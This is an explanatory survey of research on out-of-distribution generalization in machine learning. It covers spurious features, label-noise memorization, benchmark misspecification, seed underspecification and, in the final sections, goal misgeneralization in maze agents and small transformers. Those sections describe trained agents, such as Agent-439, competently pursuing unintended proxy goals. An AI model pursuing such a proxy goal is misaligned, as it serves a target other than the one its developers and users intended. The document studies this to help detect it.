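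Researchers often train many architectures to get a variety of models, but different architectures can learn much the same thing. Some researchers also discard every model whose ID accuracy is below the best before they look at OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticize one benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID accuracy and reached 98–99% with each. They reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but one would have been very hard to detect with so little variation in ID accuracy.

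This criticism is less persuasive against the original linear trend. Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch, and on the re-collected CIFAR-10 test set the points stayed on the line. Narrow sampling may explain why researchers overlooked negative correlations on harder shifts, but it doesn't explain the positive ones.

The researchers then tried five other datasets, which they chose without knowing what patterns to expect. They trained models with standard methods and no diversification, and recorded accuracy after every epoch. Four of the five datasets showed some inverse correlation.

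Models showed a clear trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that pairs two kinds of bird with two kinds of background and reverses the pairing in the test split. They also showed a clear trade-off when sorting abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 subject categories, with test abstracts from a different period. In both cases, the epoch and the training method with the best ID accuracy were poor choices for OOD accuracy.

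On CivilComments, where a model labels forum comments as toxic or not, fine-tuning the whole network produced a noticeable trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, while training only the last layer produced almost none. On hospital readmission records, the two were mostly positively correlated, and choosing a model by in-distribution accuracy would have sacrificed very little out-of-distribution accuracy.

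In the fifth dataset, of yearbook portraits from different decades, the trend was also mostly positive, with a small trade-off only among the most accurate models. A developer choosing between well-trained candidates is usually comparing models in that high-accuracy range, where the correlation can be negative even when it is strongly positive across the full range.

Teney and colleagues don't claim to know how often OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. For waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD measure is accuracy on the group where the model does worst (for example, one kind of bird on one kind of background), which is a stricter standard than average accuracy.

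### How a helpful feature becomes a harmful one

A small linear model shows how the trade-off arises. In its simplest version, the data have one invariant feature, whose relation to the target $y$ never changes, and one spurious feature:

$$y = x_{\text{inv}} + \varepsilon, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y + \alpha\,\eta$$

The terms $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent random noise. The spurious feature is a noisy copy of the target, and the amount of noise, $\alpha$, differs between the training distribution and the new one. Teney and colleagues prove that adding this feature to a regression fitted on training data lowers the ID loss and, if $\alpha$ changes enough, raises the OOD loss.

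As an invented example, let $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ each have a variance of 1, and let $\alpha^2$ be 0.25 in training. A regression on the invariant feature alone predicts $y = x_{\text{inv}}$, and its average squared error is 1 on any distribution. In training, the best regression on both features predicts $0.2\,x_{\text{inv}} + 0.8\,x_{\text{spu}}$. Its error is $0.2\,\varepsilon - 0.8\,\alpha\eta$, so its average squared error is $0.04 + 0.64\,\alpha^2$.

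| $\alpha^2$ | Error with the invariant feature only | Error with both features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (training) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 5.80 |

The model that uses the spurious feature does almost six times worse here than the one that ignores it, even though the feature only gets noisier and never reverses. But the shift has to be large. When the noise variance rises only fourfold, from 0.25 to 1, the model that uses the spurious feature is still better, and both the ID and OOD results would favour it.

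More training data from the same distribution wouldn't help, because the spurious feature is a good predictor in that distribution. Similarly, Teney and colleagues point out that if one class appears more often with one background in a set of photographs, collecting more photographs in the same way preserves the bias.

### Models that memorize wrong labels

Large datasets contain mistakes, and a big enough network can memorize them. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that this can turn the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy from positive to negative.

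Their first experiment used Colored MNIST, where each label records whether the digit is below five. The researchers flipped some of the labels at random and made the colour partly predictive of the label. They trained small networks of different widths until each fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

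The second experiment used a modified version of FMoW, the collection of satellite images. The researchers kept five kinds of object and built a training set in which 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing of object and region. They also added label noise with a probability of 0.5. They fine-tuned about 400 networks and used the original benchmark's later images as the OOD test.

Among networks that had memorized the noisy labels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were negatively correlated. With clean labels, the correlation was positive, even with the regional pairing. It was weaker but still positive for networks that trained on noisy labels without memorizing them all, whether because training stopped early, capacity was too low, or regularization was too strong. With noisy labels but no regional pairing, the correlation was close to zero. In this experiment, neither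 the regional pairing nor the memorized noise was enough on its own to make the correlation negative.

If someone has labelled a picture of a wind farm as a military facility, the wind turbines can't help a network reproduce that label, so the network has to memorize it using other details of the picture. Sanyal and colleagues use the term "nuisance features" for details that have nothing to do with the task. Spurious features can add to the problem, because networks tend to learn a simple spurious feature first and neglect the more complicated intended one.

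Their main theorem concerns a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. The distribution shift changes only the nuisance features. The theorem needs three conditions:

1. The classifier gives real weight to nuisance features. It uses $k$ of them, and each weight has a size between $\tau$ and $M$.
2. On average, the shift pushes against those weights, by at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight.
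3. The classifier's margins are small. Its largest positive total, $C$, is no more than $\tau\gamma k$.

Under these conditions, the shift turns a "yes" into a "no" with a probability of at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much the shift varies from example to example. The important quantity is $k$. Suppose that each nuisance weight is 0.1 and the shift moves each nuisance feature by 0.25 in the harmful direction. Each feature then lowers the total by 0.025. Twenty of them lower it by 0.5, and an example with a total of 1 keeps its "yes". A hundred lower it by 2.5, and the answer changes.

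This also explains why more training data can lower OOD accuracy. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. The larger sets contained more wrong labels, which the classifier fit by using more nuisance features and giving them larger weights. When all the labels were correct, more data improved both accuracies. More data doesn't always hurt when a dataset has a spurious feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that OOD accuracy on Colored MNIST under ordinary training rose from 69% with 500 examples to 90% with 2,000.

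The second condition is the most questionable. In the simulation, the researchers chose the direction of the shift after training so that it opposed the sign of each nuisance weight. A shift in an arbitrary direction would be almost perpendicular to the weights, as in the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues, and should preserve the positive correlation. Consistent with this, the simulation with noisy labels produced a negative correlation when the shift was within about 45 degrees of directly opposing the weights, and the correlation became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. The satellite experiment is better evidence because its later images come from an existing benchmark and were not chosen to make these networks fail. But a noise level of 0.5 is extreme, and on Colored MNIST the reversal appeared only at the higher noise levels.

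Unlike the clean-label result, Teney and colleagues found that out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose on waterbirds, even without added label noise. The results probably differ because the waterbirds test reverses the link between bird and background, whereas the later satellite images only lack the artificial pairing. In the linear example above, too, a spurious feature could become much less predictive before relying on it hurt accuracy.

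### Falling lines inside rising ones

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can do better on an out-of-distribution dataset overall and still do worse on many of its examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such examples.

They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one classified correctly. OODSelect then looks for a subset of a chosen size $S$ on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with ID accuracy. Trying every subset is out of the question, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

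$$\min_{\mathbf{s}\in[0,1]^d}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\mathbf{s}}\big) + \lambda\,\big(S - \lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert_1\big)^2$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the list of weights for the $d$ examples, and $\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\mathbf{s}}$ is each model's accuracy on the selected examples. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. The researchers used one set of models to choose the examples, another to tune the method, and a third to measure the correlation, so the reported correlations come from models that had no influence on the choice.

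On Terra Incognita, with images from one camera location as the OOD test, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy across models was 0.89 on all the test images and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. For models that judged whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, the OOD test used images from a hospital system absent from training, and the correlation was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images.

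The next table shows the largest subset the researchers found with a correlation of about −0.3, their threshold for accuracy on the inverse line. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

| OOD test set | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
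| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In the X-ray figures, accuracy falls on more than three quarters of the images but rises on the whole set. This requires each point of accuracy lost on the 55,000 images to come with a gain of more than 3.3 points on the other 16,433. The rise across the whole hospital system therefore comes from less than a quarter of its images. The correlation doesn't measure how steep the fall is, so a value of −0.60 could accompany a loss of ten points or of one.

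Salaudeen and colleagues have good answers to part of the objection that anyone who searches tens of thousands of examples for ones the best models get wrong will find some. If the search were only fitting the quirks of particular models, the pattern should have disappeared on other models. It persisted, in a weaker form, even when they chose the examples using some families of architecture and measured the correlation on different families. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so picking hard examples doesn't reproduce the result.

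Searching does not guarantee finding a large subset with an inverse correlation. On PACS, the search found only a small one, and the correlation was already negligible when the subset grew to 60% of the sketches.

None of this proves that spurious features cause the reversal. In a task with two answers, a model that labels X-rays "abnormal" more readily gets more of the abnormal ones right and fewer of the normal ones. A subset with too many normal X-rays could then show an inverse correlation without any spurious feature. The reported figures count against this explanation, because images with no finding make up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set. Labelling errors are harder to rule out. If a label is wrong, a better model is more likely to be marked wrong for giving the right answer, and this would happen consistently across architectures. The comparison with the most misclassified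 examples doesn't fully rule this out, since almost every model fails on those examples, which keeps the correlation close to zero.

The content of some subsets does suggest a real pattern. On Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the rejected ones resemble the training data, with the bobcat centred and in daylight. Among the chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (those affecting the lining around the lungs). But most of the datasets lack the records needed for such checks. The researchers also asked AI models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest, but the descriptions were unreliable. In the abstract of the published conference version, the researchers appropriately claim only that the positive correlation "can be" a product of mixing different kinds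 of example.

The pattern also depends on which models the researchers include. When they ran vision-language models on the same subsets without training them for the task, the correlations were strongly positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models weren't trained specifically on the ID data, so the ID and OOD sets may both have been new to them, or both may have been in their web-scale training data. Whether a subset is inverse therefore depends on the models' training as well as the images. Models trained on a particular distribution make more errors on an inverse subset as they fit that distribution better.

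### When a benchmark cannot detect reliance on a proxy

More generally, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a distribution shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes a version of these conditions in which the spurious correlation must either reverse on the new distribution or become much noisier relative to its signal.

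The linear example shows this condition both met and unmet. If the noise variance in the new distribution is 9, the model that relies on the spurious feature does far worse than the other, so the test detects that reliance. If the variance is 1, the same model does better on both distributions. A benchmark built on this second shift is misspecified, because relying on the spurious feature is still the best policy there. ID and OOD accuracy would also agree on that benchmark, and people take such agreement as evidence of robustness.

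Teney and colleagues also use the word "misspecification", but they mean that the training objective conflicts with OOD accuracy. When OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, they see a sign of misspecification, whereas Salaudeen, Koyejo and colleagues see a sign that the benchmark is not misspecified.

The latter group audited image datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts that includes Camelyon17. Most showed accuracy on the line, so the researchers consider them unsuitable for testing whether a model has avoided spurious features. They recommend prioritizing benchmarks that don't show this pattern. According to Stanford HAI, they also advise against averaging results across datasets, since the average can hide results from the few informative ones, and suggest looking for alternatives to selection rules that don't reflect the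 intended deployment. To build better tests, they propose looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the circumstances in which people collect data.

If a shift that exposes spurious features can't produce a rising line, then a benchmark with a rising line is misspecified, but a benchmark without one isn't necessarily good. Its points may scatter because the labels are noisy or because the shift is so severe that every model fails, and neither kind of benchmark would help a developer find the model with the intended goal.

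The formal definition of accuracy on the line that Salaudeen and colleagues use for OODSelect requires the relation to hold for every model $f$, but an audit can only plot models that somebody has trained. Suppose all the candidates rely on the landscape to the same degree and differ only in how well they recognize animals. Their accuracies could form a rising line even on photographs with swapped backgrounds, because a better animal recognizer does somewhat better on both sets. The benchmark could expose a model that relies on the landscape, but the sample would contain no model that didn't rely on the landscape. Teney and colleagues raised this sampling problem, which means that a rising line may sometimes reflect the choice of models as much as the choice of test.

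### Robust models or mild tests?

The linear trend can be read optimistically, as evidence that better models are more robust and that spurious features are therefore rarely a serious problem, or pessimistically, as a sign that the benchmarks leave the spurious features intact. The trend is consistent with both readings, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) uses a simulation to compare two linear regressions, one trained on a causal feature alone and the other on that feature plus several non-causal ones. The regression with all the features did better when the non-causal features kept their relation to the target in the test data, and the causal one did better when that relation changed sign. The researchers also examined the real datasets from an earlier study by Nastl and Hardt and found that the non-causal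 features' relation to the target had hardly changed, so those tests couldn't show how much ignoring such features might help elsewhere.

A shift can lower accuracy a great deal without penalizing reliance on a proxy, so "mild" can be misleading here. Salaudeen and colleagues compared OODSelect with a simpler method that picks the OOD images farthest from the training images according to CLIP, a vision-language model. The images picked by distance often still gave positive correlations, sometimes stronger than those from random subsets. Ten PACS images chosen by distance gave a correlation of 0.52, whereas ten VLCS images chosen by OODSelect gave −0.92. Whether images test for a proxy depends on whether the proxy still predicts their labels, so how unusual they look is a poor guide. This is a weakness in ordering the five patterns by the size of the shift.

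A defender of the optimistic reading could reply that the shifts in natural benchmarks are mild because shifts in the world are mild. If cows keep appearing in pastures, a model that uses the pasture to recognize them will keep working, and it seems unreasonable to penalize it for failing on photographs that nobody takes. Wenzel and colleagues' results support a similar view, that a correlation that holds in aggregate isn't really spurious. This position is reasonable for a developer who cares only about average accuracy under ordinary conditions, and the evidence for choosing models by ID accuracy mostly still applies in that case.

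Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a model's average accuracy can stay high while it fails the same people every time. A recommendation system that associates occupations with gender may do well in every country where the association holds, yet give poor recommendations to people who don't fit it. The case for caution is stronger when the developer wants to know what a model has learned, because adding more benchmarks in which the landscape still predicts the animal would not distinguish a model that recognizes animals from one that recognizes landscapes.

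## Can models with equal scores have learned different goals?

In most of the reversals described so far, a spurious feature made models more accurate on the training distribution, so selecting the most accurate model selected against the intended feature. But the training data may also contain two features that predict the label equally well, such as the landscape and the animal, and then a network gets the same score whichever it uses. D'Amour and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of failure. Identically trained models should all have the same defect if training favours a misleading feature. If training favours neither feature, the models may differ from one another because of something as arbitrary as the random seed.

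Training can leave open which of two goals a model learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and shows that it may produce goal misgeneralization. Finding out how often that happens requires experiments.

### What a good fit leaves undecided

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example of underspecification is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, an infected person passes on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.45$ with $D = 4$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well, however precise the counts are. But 30% of the population is infected at the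 peak in the first forecast, and 12% in the second.

### Retraining with only the seed changed

To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same model many times, usually changing only the seed. They checked that the copies had nearly equal ID accuracy and then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular property. If the copies vary a lot on a stress test, training probably didn't determine that property. The researchers also checked whether ID accuracy predicted the stress-test results.

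In computer vision, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
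| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. None of the correlations between ID accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images was clearly different from zero. The small differences in ImageNet accuracy were about what we would expect if errors fell at random among the copies (p = 0.20), but the differences on ObjectNet were too large for that (p = 0.002).

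We can call a network's trouble with pixelated images a weakness without describing it as a different goal. The language experiments are more relevant to goals because they test for specific shortcuts. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, from scratch with five seeds and fine-tuned each version twenty times. One task was to identify whom a pronoun refers to in sentences where the wording settles the answer. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They then measured how closely each fine-tuned copy's answers followed the actual share of women in each occupation, as they would if the copy guessed that "she" is the nurse. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy.

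McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had already run a similar experiment in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT on a dataset called MNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. A shortcut that often works on MNLI is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. A test set called HANS includes distinguishing cases, in which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50% on these cases.

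| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS, misleading relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A copy that scored 0% on the swapped sentences always accepted that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copy that scored 66% often rejected the inference, but its score wasn't far above guessing, which isn't enough to show that it had learned the intended rule. The copies differed in how much they relied on the shortcut, but on ordinary held-out examples, pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

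McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many equally good solutions, and that the seed determines which one it reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that handle these sentences relatively well and those that fail badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are two low-loss regions with higher loss between them.

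D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS test on their own 100 copies, whose MNLI accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. ID accuracy correlated more strongly with how well copies handled spelling errors (0.40 and 0.43).

### Maze agents that head for different objects

The closest evidence about goals comes from *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023). In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of that maze, a five-by-five grid with no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Each training run took about 40 minutes of computation instead of 40 hours,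 so they could repeat it hundreds of times.

Every training maze contains one yellow line, and the agent earns a reward for reaching it. The agent would therefore make the same moves whether its goal was to reach the line or to reach the yellow object. The test mazes contain a yellow gem and a line of another colour, and reaching either one ends the episode, so the agent has to choose between colour and shape.

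The researchers plotted each agent's preference against its capability. Preference is the share of test mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. Since agents also stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on their way to the line, a share of 80% counts as a full preference. Capability is the average number of steps to an object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for a randomly moving one. The capability measure helps distinguish agents that are indifferent between the two objects from agents that wander into either one by luck.

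Each batch contained 100 agents trained the same way except for the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, most still stayed competent, but many now preferred the line while others preferred the gem. This shift would be odd if the agents had learned to seek either "yellow" or "line", because the red and green lines have the same shape and neither is yellow.

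The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find the yellow line using either one. In the green channel, a green line looks just like the training line, while the gem has a different shape. In the red channel, only the gem stands out. The agents' apparent preferences for colour or shape therefore depended largely on an arbitrary choice of channel.

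To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, because the original textures made some channels more useful than others. Given a red line and a green line, similar numbers of agents preferred each, and many had no strong preference. An agent that relies on the green channel can't see the red line, so it should prefer both the green line and the yellow gem to the red line. Across the agents, preference for the green line predicted preference for the yellow gem with an $R^2$ of 0.56.

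The channel an agent relied on therefore accounts for just over half of the variation in that choice. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape. Agents trained to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel, should have behaved alike, but they split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers say they cannot explain why.

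The experiment also shows how easily designers can overlook a proxy. Many agents had learned something closer to "go to whatever is bright in the green channel" than to either of the obvious hypotheses, colour and shape.

The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on eleven pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. This preference is unlikely to be a fluke of testing, because they tested each pair in 1,000 mazes. Some unusual results are still to be expected among thousands of measurements, and the researchers dismiss one of them, an agent with slightly circular preferences, as a statistical artefact. The experiment shows that equally trained, competent agents can pursue different goals. It does not show that their scores were useless for telling them apart, because the researchers did not examine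 whether small differences in training reward predicted an agent's preferences.

### Transformers trained on ambiguous rules

More recent studies address that gap with tasks in which two rules give identical answers throughout training. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets. The counting rule accepts a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. Every training string satisfies both rules or neither. The OOD test uses only strings such as `())(`, which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

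All 270 models reached at least 99% ID accuracy. On the test strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 followed an unintended rule, accepting any string that starts with an opening bracket. A model that followed this rule on ID strings would score only about 75%, so these 18 must have handled ID strings and test strings differently. Even a correct account of how they solved the training task would have led to the wrong prediction about the test strings.

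These models also differed in depth, width and regularization, so the seed doesn't account for all of this variety. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data could move OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

English questions give a similar result. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, "doesn't". If both rules give the same answer on every training question, a model that follows either one scores 100% on them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 six-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Most scored 100% on questions where the two rules give different answers, but some scored 0%.

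Choosing between checkpoints of a single run can be just as arbitrary. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 training steps on the same kind of task. In some runs, OOD accuracy swung widely from one checkpoint to the next while ID accuracy stayed stable. The runs in which OOD accuracy stabilized all ended at 0% or 100%.

Seeds can affect capability as well as the choice of rule. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models with different starting weights were equally reliable on addition problems of the lengths they were trained on, but varied considerably on longer ones. A model that fails on the longer problems lacks the ability to solve them, whereas a transformer that always moves the first auxiliary to form a question is competently applying the wrong rule, which is much closer to having a wrong goal.

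### Picking the top scorer among tied candidates

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of training runs produce a model with the intended goal and that, among candidates with nearly equal scores, the score is unrelated to the goal. The top scorer then has the intended goal with probability $p$, however many candidates the developer trains. If $p$ is 0.3, a batch of twenty has a 99.9% chance ($1 - 0.7^{20}$) of containing at least one model with the intended goal, but the top scorer still has only a 30% chance of being one.

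Selecting a model by its score helps very little when score and goal are only weakly correlated. The best of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation is 0.07, as between MNLI and HANS accuracy, the candidate with the best ID score should be only about 0.13 standard deviations above the mean on the stress test. On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the copies that McCoy and colleagues trained averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Choosing by ID accuracy would raise expected accuracy on these pairs to about 30%, while choosing by the HANS result itself would raise it to about 50%. Even with a correlation of 0.27, the top of the interval, choosing by ID accuracy would raise it only to 34%.

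ID accuracy was a better guide for the BiT networks on ObjectNet, where the correlation was 0.47. But those networks differed so little that choosing the best of twenty by ID accuracy would gain less than half a percentage point.

The model with the top score may not actually be better, even on the training distribution. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on one task. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09% better than average on the test set. The larger version varied more from run to run, and its validation scores predicted test performance better, so such near-ties are common but not universal.

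If goals and scores are unrelated and one run in 512 behaves like Agent-439, a developer who picks the top scorer has a 1 in 512 chance of choosing such an agent, however many candidates there are. That rate is only a rough estimate because it comes from a single case. The risk is greater if the unusual goal brings a slightly higher score. In the extreme case where such an agent always scores highest, the developer picks one whenever the batch contains one. That happens 3.8% of the time with 20 candidates and 62% of the time with 500, so a larger search increases the risk. If the intended goal brings the higher score, a larger search reduces the risk.

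### Do most runs learn the same goal anyway?

These calculations matter only if the candidates have different goals. Architectures and training methods have inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. If the bias is strong enough, nearly every run learns the same goal and the seed hardly matters. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that using ID performance to select models for OOD performance requires additional assumptions. A developer might hope that a good inductive bias can serve as such an assumption.

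Several of the same experiments also suggest that runs often agree. Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, and all of them leaned towards the nesting rule. All the one-layer transformers trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, learned the counting rule. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, the training data could matter more than the seed. When the data contained no sentences with a clause embedded in the middle, the models trained from all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct grammatical rule. Most maze agents in the first batch preferred the yellow gem.

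Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide the most systematic support. They trained 108 maze agents to reach one object, or two in succession, of particular colours and shapes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they scored every object and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose in held-out pairs. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, so the preferences were coherent even though nothing in training required it. The preferences also followed from the agents' training histories. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Such patterns would be hard to find if random seeds largely determined preferences. But each agent had a different training history, so the study can't show how much two agents with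 the same history would differ.

Seeds seem to matter most when the training data partly supports both rules. Qin and colleagues mixed sentences that encourage the correct grammatical rule with sentences that encourage the shortcut, and among the runs that stabilized, some learned the correct rule and others learned the shortcut. Larger models don't necessarily generalize more alike. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Individual six-layer models were more consistent, but the rule they applied varied from model to model. All of these networks are small, and nobody has retrained a frontier model dozens of times to see whether its goals change.

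Even runs that agree may have learned the wrong goal. Weight decay made the bracket models more uniform, but it favoured the nesting rule in two-layer models and the counting rule in one-layer and three-layer models. The 50 seeds that failed to learn the grammatical rule all had 100% ID accuracy, so choosing among them could not have produced a model that had learned it. To get one, a developer would have to change the training data or the architecture.

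## Does goal misgeneralization arise under the conditions that break the correlation?

OOD accuracy can stop correlating with ID accuracy when models rely on a spurious feature. The best-known cases of goal misgeneralization are similar, with a proxy goal in place of the spurious feature. The analogy is close enough to be useful for model selection, but it doesn't hold in several respects, and nobody seems to have measured the ID-OOD correlation across agents with different goals.

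### Telling a wrong goal from a broken agent

Langosco and colleagues wanted a formal way to distinguish an agent that competently does the wrong thing from one that has stopped working. They compare two explanations of its moves. Either it is an "agent" that pursues some reward function $R$, or it is a "device" $d$ that follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. For a sequence of moves $\tau$, they define

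$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The prior weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward function or device was before anyone saw the moves. So $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of these moves if the system has a goal, averaged over its possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is their probability if the system is a device, averaged over possible devices. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average for the moves it makes there.

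The researchers calculated both quantities in a small grid maze where every accessible square is a possible goal. A lower number means a better explanation:

| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training maze | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized one route, moves randomly elsewhere | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
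| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

By this measure, the policy that walks to the goal's old position is as goal-directed as the one that finds the goal anywhere, and only their rewards differ. The method is hard to use outside toy environments because it requires choosing a prior over possible goals, and the sums soon become too large to compute. In their other experiments, the researchers inferred the goal from the agent's behavior.

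They also suggest two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment is diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail in a new environment.
2. Some proxy correlates with the reward in training, but correlates much less with it, or negatively, in the new environment.

The proxy condition is almost the definition of a spurious feature, and it describes the kind of shift that can break the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Breaking the correlation doesn't require the capability condition, because a model's accuracy can collapse whether or not its capabilities are robust.

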